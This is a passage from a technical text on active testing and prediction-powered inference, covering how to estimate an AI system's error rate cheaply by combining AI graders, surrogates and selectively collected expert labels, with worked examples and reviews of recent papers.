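The labels are used only to train the surrogate, so the estimate needs no weights and avoids two weaknesses of LURE. If the sampling rule is poor early in a study, the labels LURE collects then stay badly weighted, whereas a retrained surrogate revises its prediction for every item. A mislabelled item with a large weight can also distort LURE's estimate, but for a surrogate it is only one training example among many.

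The researcher can also choose items by any rule, even a deterministic one. Kossen and colleagues always label the item with the highest *expected weighted disagreement*. This score is high when more data would change the surrogate's prediction of the item's label and that change would affect the loss.

With this approach, nothing corrects the surrogate's remaining errors, so the estimate is no longer unbiased. Whether it is still more accurate than a random sample depends on how many labels the sample would have. If the surrogate's average is 2 points off, it is as accurate for the company as 400 random labels. With more labels than that, the random sample is more accurate unless the new labels also improve the surrogate.

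In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues evaluated image classifiers on pools of 2,000 images with up to 50 labels. The surrogates had learned from 40,000 training images, so retraining them on 50 more made no noticeable difference, and the researchers left them fixed. The resulting estimates used no test labels, yet were much more accurate than LURE's estimates with the same surrogates and all 50 labels.

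This means trusting the grader, and it worked because the test images came from the same source as the training images. In another experiment, they differed. The evaluated model was trained on 2,000 handwritten digits with no 7s, while the test pool contained 7s in their usual proportion. With regular retraining, filling in the losses still beat both LURE and random sampling. Without retraining, both it and LURE did poorly at every budget.

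### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every few labels takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoid training in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They put a small number of randomly chosen labelled examples in a language model's prompt and use its predictions, without further updates, to set the LURE sampling probabilities.

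The main experiment evaluated the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, each with and without examples in the prompt. The four tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, to separate subjective from objective sentences, and to detect hate speech. With budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing lowered the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Berrada and colleagues measure squared error, which falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so random sampling would need nearly 50% more labels to match this error.

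The small model was a good surrogate even when the evaluated model was ten times its size. Sampling by the surrogate's own uncertainty worked well, and it requires running the evaluated model only on the items chosen for labelling. On a fifth, harder dataset, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, active testing still beat random sampling in most settings. With fixed surrogates of this kind, filling in the losses usually did much worse than LURE.

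Active testing performed poorly in one combination, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate on film reviews, with examples in the prompt in both roles. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. They examined the 45 reviews with a log loss above 5, meaning that the evaluated model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%, and found that 75% were mislabeled. A strong surrogate is confident about such reviews, so active testing rarely selects them. When it does select one, the review's very large loss gets a large weight because selection was so unlikely. The smaller surrogate was less confident and did not cause this problem.

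Removing the high-loss reviews fixed the problem, but it would be risky in a real evaluation. A quarter of the 45 labels were correct, so the filter also removed some of the evaluated model's most confident mistakes and made the model look better than it was.

Someone who runs active testing only once also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues use a *bootstrap*, which resamples the weighted losses many times and measures how much their average varies. The method treats the losses as independent, although each draw depends on which items are left, and it has no theoretical guarantee. They report 88% coverage for the nominal 95% intervals in one part of the paper, and about 94% for most runs with at least 100 labels in another. These intervals are for the mean squared error of the estimate, so even with perfect coverage they would not be confidence intervals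 for the company's fault rate.

### Adding predictions to active testing

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, from July 2026, puts predictions into the LURE estimate and supplies the missing confidence intervals. It needs a cheap prediction of every item's label. From this it computes a *proxy loss* ℓ̃, the loss the evaluated model would have if the cheap prediction were correct. With R̃ for the average proxy loss over the pool, the estimate is

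R̂(λ) = (1/n_b) Σ v_t · ( ℓ_t − λ(ℓ̃_t − R̃) ).

ℓ̃ − R̃ averages zero over the whole pool, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With λ = 0 it is ordinary LURE. The sampling rule now draws items in proportion to the surrogate's prediction of the root mean square of the quantity in the large brackets. For the company, with λ = 1, the standard error is 0.92 points for 500 draws with replacement, slightly below the 0.95 in the table.

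The best λ depends on the sampling rule, which depends on λ, so it can't be estimated directly from a single study. The paper offers fixed values instead. If the true and proxy losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance when the LURE estimates of the two losses have a correlation above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 does so when the correlation is above 0.25. Another option is to estimate a substitute for the best λ from the labels and update it periodically, which adds a small bias that vanishes in large samples.

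The experiments used 500 labels and 1,000 trials on four regression datasets and two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The new method generally had a lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE and filled-in losses. However, filling in the losses was sometimes better with very few labels, and the new method with λ = 1 only matched random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. The method's 90% intervals were also narrower than those of random sampling and LURE, and reached 90% coverage with the same number of labels or fewer.

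Random sampling beat LURE on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate tracked the true losses poorly, which led LURE to give large weights to some items with large losses. The new method used the same surrogate but was less affected, because the predictions already accounted for part of each loss and left less for a bad weight to multiply. Further tests showed that the gain needs both parts of the method, since combining the new sampling rule with the old estimate, or the new estimate with the old sampling rule, gave worse results.

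Wu and colleagues later compared prediction-powered active testing with pro-active inference on seven datasets. Pro-active inference was more precise at most budgets on four datasets and less precise at every budget on the other three. On those three, the first update tended to make the predictions worse. Worse predictions harm both the choice of items and the estimate in pro-active inference, whereas their version of prediction-powered active testing kept the predictions in the estimate fixed.

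### Choosing benchmark questions from other models' results

Someone testing a new language model on a public benchmark can often also predict its results from how hundreds of earlier models did on the same questions. A "label" here is the verdict on one answer, and the cost comes from running the new model and grading its answers.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, summarise past results with a *factor model*, which describes each model i by a short list of numbers u_i, roughly its skills, and each question j by a list v_j of the skills it requires. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is σ(u_iᵀv_j), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

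The method initially estimates a new model's skills as the average of earlier models' skills, and updates the estimates after every answer. It first favours the questions most informative about the new model's overall accuracy, then shifts towards questions with a large √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer. The accuracy estimate comes from an early form of pro-active inference, so its confidence interval is valid in large samples even if the factor model is wrong.

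Wu and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half by release date as historical data for the newer half. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions chosen by the method gave as narrow an interval as 7,515 sampled uniformly. Across budgets on two sets of benchmarks, the gain over uniform sampling was four- to fivefold. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets.

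The fivefold figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the uniform baseline divides the weighted number of correct answers by the size of the benchmark, instead of averaging the answers collected. For a model with accuracy θ, this gives 1/(1 − θ) times the variance of a plain average. At 50% accuracy, a fivefold gain over the baseline would therefore be a 2.5-fold gain over a plain average. The comparison with the strongest alternative does not have this problem. Wu and colleagues picked that alternative after seeing the results, which favours it, and their method still had an effective sample size 1.8 to 2.4 times as large.

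The gains remained substantial when only 12% to 42% of past results were available, but with 0.1% they were small and disappeared at the two largest budgets. For a benchmark with no history, Wu and colleagues borrowed skills from MMLU-Pro questions with similar wording and gained at most 32% over uniform sampling. Tuning also takes extra queries on other models, so the method suits an organisation that tests many models on the same questions better than one that tests a single model once.

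### When the surrogate shares the model's blind spots

Suppose the company's AI system and its surrogate share a factual error that makes 100 of the 10,000 answers faulty. The surrogate predicts that these answers are correct. If the company fills in the losses with the surrogate's predictions, its estimated error rate is one percentage point too low.

With LURE, the estimate stays unbiased but varies widely between samples, as it did when the grader confidently rated dangerous answers safe. If the surrogate makes each of the 100 answers a tenth as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, 500 labels have a 61% chance of including none of them.

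Such overlaps are common among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. An ensemble of language models may therefore be a less diverse surrogate than it looks.

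Choosing a surrogate from another developer should help. In Berrada and colleagues' tests, Google's small Gemma 3 was a particularly efficient surrogate for Llama 2 on MMLU. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture. But it also found more overlap between the errors of accurate models, so switching developers may help less as models improve.

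Using a different type of model as the surrogate may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language model judges with cheaper specialised judges called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to reason at high effort. Some of these "errors" may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, which no judge could have known. The effect on active testing is the same, because it treats the human label as the truth and the surrogate still fails to predict the disagreement.

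Past benchmark results can also miss new kinds of failure. If every earlier model answered a question correctly, the factor model will probably predict that the next one will too. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the default uniform share of 5% guarantees such a question only about a 0.6% chance of selection when the budget is 1,500 of 12,000 questions. A new model that gets such questions wrong could therefore receive too high a score. In Wu and colleagues' tests, coverage did not fall for more recent models, so such failures were probably rare, but all of those models came from the same public leaderboard.

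## Splitting a budget between cheap and expensive raters

So far we have assumed that the AI grader is free and that the company has it grade all 10,000 answers. But a good grader may be a large model that reasons at length about each answer, and so cost money to run, and a company with millions of logged answers has to decide how many to grade. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) work out how many items a cheap rater should see and which of those should also go to an expensive rater, given the price of each.

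### A single labelling rate

Write c for the price of a cheap rating as a fraction of the price of an expert label. If the company grades T answers and sends each of them to an expert with probability p, it pays the equivalent of T(c + p) expert labels. It still uses the active estimate, so the variance is

(1/T) · (V − M + M/p),

where V is the variance of the labels and M is the mean squared residual. Doubling T doubles the cost and halves the variance, so the product of cost and variance is the same for every T:

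(c + p) · (V − M + M/p).

This product is the price of precision, and the company wants the p that makes it smallest. Multiplied out, it has two terms that depend on p. One is p(V − M), which rises with p, and the other is cM/p, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

p = √( c · M/(V − M) ).

Suppose the AI grader costs 1% of an expert's price. For the company, V = 0.16 and M = 0.08, so the best rate of expert labeling is √0.01, or 10%. The product of cost and variance per item is then 0.11 × 0.88 = 0.0968. With experts alone it is V, or 0.16, so the grader cuts the cost of a given precision by 39.5%.

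The formula for p doesn't include the budget, so a company with more money should grade more answers and keep sending a tenth of them to experts.

### When the cheap rater isn't worth its price

For a poor enough cheap rater, the formula gives a rate above 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore set the rate to 100%, which means ignoring the cheap rater, whenever

M ≥ V/(1 + c).

At the company's prices, this happens once the grader is wrong on 15.8% of answers, close to the 16% limit for a free grader.

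The condition is too lenient when the two prices are closer together. It comes from a cost formula that charges for a cheap rating on every item, even at a rate of 100%, where the cheap rating has no effect on the estimate. A company that drops the grader also stops paying for it. At the best rate the product equals (√M + √(c(V − M)))², and this is below V only if

M < V · ((1 − c)/(1 + c))².

When the grader costs 1% of an expert's price, the limit on its error rate barely changes, from 15.8% to 15.4%. When it costs 20%, the published condition allows an error rate of up to 13.3%, but the grader saves money only if its error rate is below 7.1%. The company's grader has an 8% error rate, so it would meet the published condition but make the evaluation 4.7% more expensive than using experts alone.

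### Rates that differ between items

The company can do better by sending hard answers to experts more often. As in the rule without prices, the best labelling probability is proportional to e(x), the root mean squared residual. Prices only determine the overall level:

π(x) = γ · e(x), with γ = √( c/(V − M) ).

For the company, γ is √(0.01/0.08), or about 0.354. Easy answers then have a 5% chance of reaching an expert, and hard ones have a 20% chance. The average rate is 8%, the product is 0.09 × 0.72 = 0.0648, and the saving rises to 59.5%.

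The table shows what the company would buy to match the classical estimate from 500 labels, with its standard error of 1.79 points.

| | Answers graded by AI | Expert labels | Total cost, in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| One rate, 10% | 2,750 | 275 | 302.5 |
| 5% of easy and 20% of hard answers | 2,250 | 180 | 202.5 |

If the company instead spent the full equivalent of 500 expert labels, it would grade 5,556 answers, send 444 of them to experts and reach a standard error of 1.14 points. Grading the whole pool would leave money for 400 expert labels and give a standard error of 1.17 points, so a company that has already graded everything loses only 0.03 points. With a budget worth more than 900 labels, the company would run out of answers to grade, because the pool holds only 10,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave that case to future work, but once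 every answer is graded, the problem is again how to divide a fixed number of expert labels over a fixed pool.

Even a free grader has limited value here. As its price falls towards zero, the best rates fall too, and the company grades more answers for each expert label. The saving approaches 50% with a single rate and 68% with separate rates, and only a more accurate grader would raise those limits.

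When cheap ratings are expensive, γ · e(x) can exceed 1 for the items with the largest errors. The full rule clips the probability at 1 and adjusts the others:

π(x) = min( γ · e(x), 1 ), with γ = √( (c + s)/(V − M′) ).

Here s is the share of items that always go to the expensive rater, and M′ is the part of M that comes from the remaining items. Which items belong in which group depends on a threshold for e(x) that has no formula, so Angelopoulos and colleagues search a grid of values. (They also cap γ so that no item below the threshold gets a probability above 1.)

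For the company, clipping starts when the grader costs 25% of an expert's price. At 30%, experts label every hard answer and 26% of the easy ones, and the company saves only 9% compared with using experts alone. The grader's verdict cancels out of the estimate for any answer certain to go to an expert. Since the company can recognise hard questions without the grader, it could skip the grader for those answers and cut its costs by another 8%. A researcher who gets uncertainty scores from the cheap rater can't do this.

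### Learning the rates from data

These rules use V, M and e(x), which nobody knows before collecting labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried estimating them from a related dataset and, separately, from a burn-in that sends the first 200 items to the expensive rater.

They tested the first approach on Chatbot Arena, estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 across 1,073 comparisons. The expensive rater was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verdict was the majority of ten runs, half of them with the two answers in reverse order. The cheap rater was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of models. They also used those other pairs to estimate V and M.

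To reach a root mean squared error of 0.05, the item-dependent rule needed about 40% of the budget required with Gemini alone. This target is coarse, since 100 ratings of randomly chosen items are always enough to reach it for a yes-or-no verdict. The savings grew as the target became more precise. But the experiment measures how well a small model can replace a larger one that it was trained to imitate. Any bias in Gemini's judgement remains in the estimate, and human ratings may be harder to predict than Gemini's.

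The team also built an easy/hard version of the test, keeping only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's uncertainty. They designed it to favour item-dependent rates, and it widened those rates' lead over the single rate. But the saving compared with using Gemini alone was slightly smaller, as reaching the same error took about 50% of the budget.

In a test on attributed question answering, the expensive rater was a person, who marked an answer as good only if it was correct and the cited document supported it. The cheap rater was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained to judge whether one text supports another. After a burn-in of 200 human labels, both rules consistently beat human labels alone, but the item-dependent rule was only slightly better than the single-rate rule. Its advantage was similarly small with Gemma's scores on the full Chatbot Arena data. On both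 datasets, the uncertainty scores varied too little between items, or tracked the errors too poorly, for the item-dependent rule to gain much.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that an oracle rule often did far better than these results, which they take as a reason to work on better uncertainty estimates. Better estimates can't close the whole gap, because the oracle uses the actual squared error on each item instead of its expected value. If the company knew exactly which of the grader's verdicts were wrong, it would send only those to experts and save 93%, but with what it knows before labelling, it can save at most 59.5%.

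A burn-in also reduces the saving in a small study. Suppose the company uses its first 200 expert labels to learn the rates, learns them perfectly, and then combines the burn-in average with the later estimate, weighting each by its precision. Matching the precision of the classical estimate from 500 labels would cost as much as about 322 expert labels, a saving of 36% instead of 59.5%. The burn-in matters less if the budget is larger or the company can reuse the rates for its next system.

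Scores that are all wrong by the same factor do some harm here, unlike in the problem with a fixed pool and budget, where only the scores' proportions matter. If the company's scores understated every error rate tenfold, it would send 1.1% of easy answers and 4.6% of hard ones to experts. It would spend too much on grading and too little on correction, but would still save 49%. As before, overconfidence about only some items is more dangerous.

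### Annotating text with a model's stated confidence

Social scientists often have a fixed collection of texts and a language model that can annotate all of them for very little money. In confidence-driven inference, Gligorić and colleagues use GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people label. They treat the model's annotations as free and spend the whole budget on human labels. Besides the political leaning of news texts, they tested the method on three other targets, with more varied results.

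The table shows the gain in effective sample size over a human-only estimate with the same 500 labels. The last column gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals computed as if GPT-4o's annotations were correct.

| Target | Confidence-driven | Uniform, with predictions | Coverage, GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on how polite a request seems | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of first-person plurals ("we", "our") on the same | +319% | −8% | 69% |
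| Link between affirming words and agreement that global warming is serious | +103% | +14% | 0% |

To match 1,000 human labels, the method needed between about 250 and 750 across all five targets.

We probably can't infer much about GPT-4o from the 319% gain. With uniform sampling, its predictions made the estimate slightly worse. The confidence-driven version tuned the weight on the predictions, and for the two politeness targets it also accounted for leverage. If few requests contain "we", uniform sampling wastes most labels on requests without it, and a researcher could fix that without a language model.

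The global-warming target shows why human labels are still necessary. GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on this task than on the other two, but its annotations alone gave an odds ratio above 1 when the true ratio was below 1. Its errors were evidently related to the affirming words the researchers were studying.

Replacing GPT-4o with the even cheaper GPT-3.5 barely changed the gains for the two politeness targets, which were 32% and 321%, but reduced the gain for right-leaning news from 64% to 23%. All of these figures are rough. In a separate test of the global-warming target with the same budget, the gain was 43% instead of 103%. Adding noise to the stated confidences in that test lowered the gain only to 41%, perhaps because the error model learns to give less weight to a noisy score.

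### Choosing among several predictors

A company may have a choice of graders at different prices. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (May 2026) gives a method for choosing, for each item, which predictors to pay for, whether to collect a label, and how much weight to give each prediction. The pool is fixed, and one budget covers both predictions and labels.

For each possible set of predictors, the method estimates the residual it would leave on an item, using features that cost little to obtain, such as the length of a document. The labelling probability π is again proportional to the root mean squared residual. As long as no probability reaches 1, the routing rule amounts to choosing the set with the smallest value of

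(price of the predictions) + 2π − π²,

with prices measured in expert labels. The expert's fee accounts for one π, and the rest is the cost of the variance that the unlabelled items leave behind. A prediction that lowers an item's labelling probability by one percentage point is therefore worth almost 2% of an expert label.

Suppose the company's budget gives the usual rates of 5% for easy answers and 20% for hard ones with its 1% grader. A second grader costs 5% of an expert's price and is wrong on 1% of easy answers and 8% of hard ones, which would lower the rates to 3.5% and 10%. For an easy answer, the total is 0.108 with the first grader and 0.119 with the second, so the first is the better choice. For a hard answer, the totals are 0.37 and 0.24, so the second grader is well worth its higher price.

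The experiments covered simulated data, US census incomes, a bank's sales calls, and AI-written hospital discharge summaries. In the hospital task, the target was the share of summaries that matched the patient's laboratory record. The researchers had altered half of the records, so the labels came from those changes and not from doctors.

Across 47 combinations of dataset, prices and budget, the method's 90% intervals were on average 20% narrower than classical intervals from the same deployment budget. A classical study would need about 56% more labels to narrow its intervals that much. Ordinary active inference narrowed the intervals by 13% with the expensive predictor and 4% with the cheap one. Coverage averaged 91%, but each combination had only 25 trials, too few to reliably detect a coverage problem in any one combination.

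Routing accounts for only part of the improvement. A version that used only the expensive predictor, with a tuned weight and a learned error model, narrowed the intervals by 15%. On the bank data, the full method used the cheap predictor alone for at least 90% of customers and beat the better single-predictor version by 1.7%. On the income data, where combining the predictors helped, the margin was 7.5%.

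The budgets also leave out the fully labelled burn-in that the method needs for calibration. This is reasonable for a hospital that will monitor the same system for years, but in a one-off study it makes the method look better than it is.

### How much a judge can save when it is no better than the model

Developers most need cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may well be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a model is better than its judge, the judge can save only a limited number of labels, even if its ratings are free and unlimited.

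They consider yes-or-no scores and a uniformly random sample of true labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, the judge can multiply the effective sample size, relative to the classical estimate, by at most

1/(1 − ρ²).

Power tuning reaches this limit when the pool is very large, and no other unbiased estimator that uses only the two sets of scores can do better. The company's grader has ρ² ≈ 0.55, so the limit is a factor of 2.2.

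The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half, and the factor at most two, if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model. These limits don't apply to the company's grader, because it agrees with the experts on 92% of answers and the AI system gets only 80% right.

The argument is short for a judge that gives calibrated probabilities. Let b be the model's true success rate and A the average probability that the judge assigns to the correct verdict. Calibration makes the judge's mean squared error equal to (1 − A)/2, and the variance of the true scores is b(1 − b). If A is no larger than b, then

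1 − ρ² = (1 − A)/(2b(1 − b)) ≥ 1/(2b) ≥ 1/2.

A good model succeeds so often that its true scores vary little. If a judge makes as many errors as the model has failures, the judge's scores leave much of that variation unexplained.

A judge comes close to a factor of two only if its errors are of a particular kind. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are faulty and the judge flags all of them, plus an equal number of sound ones. The factor is then 1.98, because experts only have to determine which of the flagged answers are faulty. In a more ordinary case, the company's next system might be faulty 5% of the time, and the grader might catch 60% of the faults but also flag enough sound answers that it agrees with the experts on 92% of all answers. Its verdicts would then help only as much as 20% more expert labels. A grader that flagged a random 5% of answers would agree with the experts on 90.5%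 and flag the right share of answers, but it would not save any expert labels.

The limit is even lower when the new model gets right everything the judge gets right, and more. In that case, the factor is at most 1.125 on yes-or-no questions scored against the judge's answers. Without correction, the judge would rank these better models in exactly the reverse order, because it would count each improvement as a mistake.

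Dorner and colleagues also measured ρ for the leading models of 2024. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two unless a top model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge of open-ended answers, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Replacing the verdicts of Llama 3.1 405B with its probabilities raised the factor on MMLU, but it was still below two when it judged models of similar or greater ability.

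The theorem allows larger savings when checking an answer is easier than producing one, or when a specialised judge has plenty of training data. If a judge makes half as many errors as the model, by the same probability-based measure, the limit rises to four.

The theorem also doesn't cover unequal sampling, as Dorner and colleagues acknowledge. They looked at the 57 subjects of MMLU separately, since a judge that is worse overall may still be better in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama, the factor was below two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in six subjects for Claude and one for Llama. These figures include the gain within each subject, but not what a researcher could gain by moving labels from subjects where the judge is reliable to those where it isn't.

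That gain can exceed the limit. Suppose a new system gives sound answers 90% of the time and the grader agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Among the easy answers, which make up four fifths of the pool, 5% are faulty and the grader is wrong on 0.25%. Among the hard ones, 30% are faulty and the grader is wrong on 49%. With uniform sampling, the theorem caps the gain at a factor of two. If the company instead makes hard answers 14 times as likely to reach an expert, as the oracle rule requires, the classical estimate would need 2.8 times as many labels to be equally precise, assuming the grader's verdicts are free and the pool is very large. Neyman's allocation without the grader would give a factor of only 1.3. The grader adds so much because it is far more accurate than the system on the easy answers, which are most of the pool.

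## How many labels are saved, and when random sampling does better

### Two measures and several baselines

Researchers report the gain from active sampling in two ways. Zrnic and Candès use the *share of budget saved*, which is the percentage fewer labels the active method needs than the baseline to produce intervals of the same average width. Wu and colleagues use *effective sample size*. They give both methods the same number of labels and multiply that number by the ratio of the baseline's variance to the active method's. If the effective sample size is m times the number of labels, the share saved is roughly 1 − 1/m, so it is about 50% when m is 2 and about 80% when m is 5.

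A given percentage saving in labels corresponds to a smaller percentage reduction in interval width. A method that saves 25% of the labels would narrow the interval by only about 13% if the researcher still collected the full number.

The reported saving depends more on the baseline than on the measure. The company's active estimate, with 500 well-chosen labels and a standard error of 1.05 points, could support any of three claims about the saving.

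| Baseline, with random sampling | Labels it would need | Share saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted labels, no predictions | 1,748 | 71% | 3.5 |
| Plain average of the labels (classical) | 1,449 | 65% | 2.9 |
| Predictions corrected by labels | 781 | 36% | 1.6 |

Wu and colleagues call the first and weakest baseline "uniform sampling". Li and colleagues measure effective sample size against the third baseline, while Ma and Candès use the second, so their figures are not comparable.

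### What the first experiments saved

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference with a fixed model on three datasets whose labels they already had. In each trial they revealed only the labels that a method selected, and they ran 1,000 trials at each budget.

For the Pew survey, a model was trained on half of the respondents to predict approval from details such as age, education and political affiliation, and approval was then estimated in the other half. For the Californian census data, a model was again trained on half, a second model predicted the size of its errors, and sampling was based on predicted error and leverage. The AlphaFold test used existing predictions of whether each protein site lies in a region without fixed structure. All the methods came close to their nominal 90% coverage.

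The last two columns of the table follow from the reported savings. They show roughly how many labels would match 1,000 classical ones.

| Target | Saved against classical | Saved against uniform with predictions | Labels needed, uniform with predictions | Labels needed, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% | 200 | 150 |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% | 400 | 300 |
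| Effect of age on income | about 80% | over 60% | 500 | 200 |
| AlphaFold odds ratio | over 75% | 20–25% | 320 | 250 |

For Biden's approval, using the predictions saves about 800 of the 1,000 labels, and choosing whom to survey saves another 50. The predictions also account for most of the saving on Trump's approval and on the AlphaFold odds ratio. The choice of items accounts for a large part of the saving only in the census data, where leverage probably helps.

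The budgets don't include the labels that trained the survey and census models. That is fair for a pollster with years of similar surveys, but a researcher with no labeled data would have to buy those labels or risk doing worse than uniform sampling, as happened with the survey model trained on only ten replies.

### How much predictions can save

Since most of the savings usually come from the predictions, a researcher should first estimate how many labels they would save under random sampling. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for estimating a mean. With a very large pool, the best-weighted predictions save a share ρ² of the labels, where ρ is again the correlation between the predictions and the true labels. This matches the 1/(1 − ρ²) limit on effective sample size.

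For a yes-or-no grader, their formulas give

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(q₁ + q₀ − 1)² / ( p(1 − p) ),

where θ is the true fault rate, p is the share of answers flagged, and q₁ and q₀ are the grader's chances of judging faulty and sound answers correctly. The company's grader has ρ² ≈ 0.55, so its predictions could save at most 55% of the labels without any active sampling.

Labeling savings are much smaller when the outcome is rare. A grader that catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers saves about 46% of the labels if 20% of answers are faulty. If only 2% are faulty, it saves about 22%, because more than half of its flags are false alarms.

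Chen and colleagues applied their formulas to three medical datasets. They calculated how many labels would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size, with and without predictions. The table shows the results for the best of the three models they tried on each dataset.

| Target | Unlabelled items | ρ² | Labels without predictions | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
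| Difference between the shares of two pancreatic cell types | 500 | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Average systolic blood pressure | 2,000 | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 10,000 | under 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The melanoma model had an AUROC of 0.83, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and the model saved 3% of the labels. The cell model was nearly perfect, but it saved 61% of the labels rather than 98% because there were only 500 unlabelled cells. In simulations with 50 labels, the benefit of a larger pool levelled off once the pool was 10 to 20 times the size of the labelled sample.

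The rule of thumb also assumes that the researcher knows the best weight λ for the predictions. Estimating it from a handful of labels adds noise. For normally distributed labels and predictions and a very large pool, *No Free Lunch* proves that tuned predictions beat the classical estimate only if the correlation is stronger than

1/√(n_b − 2).

The threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.045 with 500. Cross-fitting the weight on two halves of the labels raises these thresholds to 0.35 and 0.06. Even useless predictions raise the variance only slightly, by about 5% with 20 labels and 0.2% with 500 when the weight is not cross-fitted.

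AlphaFold's predictions have a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, but in the paper's tests on real data they began to help only at about 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting. A researcher wouldn't notice this problem from the interval, because when the same labels set the weight and estimate the variance, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than the classical one, even if the estimate is less precise. With 20 labels, this interval's coverage fell to 87%, lower than that of either the classical or the cross-fitted interval.

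### Seven datasets

In the most demanding comparison, from October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested pro-active inference against simpler methods on seven datasets, not counting the card-fraud data, where coverage failed.

Every target is a proportion, and the budgets range from 2.5% to 25% of the pool in ten steps. Except on the AlphaFold data, the predictor is a logistic regression updated with each new label. Each of the two benchmark rows is an average over about 2,200 language models. A "yes" for random sampling, or for uniform sampling with predictions, means that pro-active inference was more precise than that method at every budget.

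| Target | Pool | Budgets at which it beat sequential active inference | Beat random sampling? | Beat uniform with predictions? | Did updates improve predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Puerto Rico earning over $50,000 | 9,071 | 10 of 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 10 of 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy on five other benchmarks | 9,574 | 10 of 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
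| Disordered protein sites (AlphaFold) | 10,802 | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes | No updates |
| Malware among software files | 67,218 | 10 of 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Compounds active against HIV | 20,560 | 3 of 10 | No | No | No |
| People who have lost money to online scams (Pew) | 4,273 | 10 of 10 | No | No | No |

Pro-active inference beat its sequential predecessor in 62 of 70 settings, so it is usually the better choice when the whole pool is available from the start. It did not reliably beat simpler designs. On the scam survey, it beat the sequential method in every comparison, but random sampling without a model always did better than both.

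The wins over random sampling are also less certain than the losses, because "random sampling" here is the weak baseline from the first table. For a language model that answers half of the questions correctly, pro-active inference would need a multiplier above 2 to beat a plain average, which is a stronger baseline. The two losses would be larger against that baseline.

Wu and colleagues deliberately did little tuning. Both active methods sampled by the score 2·min(p, 1 − p), mixed equally with uniform sampling. A square-root score or a mixing proportion chosen from data might have reversed some of the losses.

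### Three diagnostics

Wu and colleagues looked for properties of each dataset that would explain these results, and found three.

The first diagnostic, b² from the theory of pro-active inference, measures how much the initial model's residuals share the same sign. It ranges from 0, when positive and negative residuals cancel, to 1, when all residuals have the same sign, as with the company's grader. Pro-active inference tended to gain more over the sequential method when b² was higher, as the theory predicts.

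Part of that gain comes from fixing the number of labels, which the comb of Kuang and colleagues also does for a model that never changes. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) recommends another method, *conditional Poisson sampling*, which in effect repeats the whole set of coin flips until exactly the planned number of items is selected. Repeating the flips slightly shifts each item's chance of selection, so the method first adjusts the coins to give every item its intended probability.

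Skalnes and Oberst prove that in large samples, fixing the number of labels never gives a higher variance than ordinary coin flips with the same probabilities. The gain depends on the covariance between the estimate and the number of labels, and for a mean it is zero if the predictions are right on average for every kind of item. For the company, whose grader misses some faults but never reports false ones, fixing the number would lower the standard error around the pool average from 0.97 to 0.91 points, the same as for pro-active inference. But Skalnes and Oberst also found that simple random sampling can have a lower variance than either design when the probabilities come from a very bad predictor.

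The second diagnostic is the expected change in the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, after the model learns from one label. The expected change was a decrease, which is an improvement, on the income data and both sets of benchmarks, where pro-active inference beat uniform sampling with predictions. It was an increase on the malware, HIV and scam data, where pro-active inference lost. A split this clean across six datasets would happen by chance once in 20 times.

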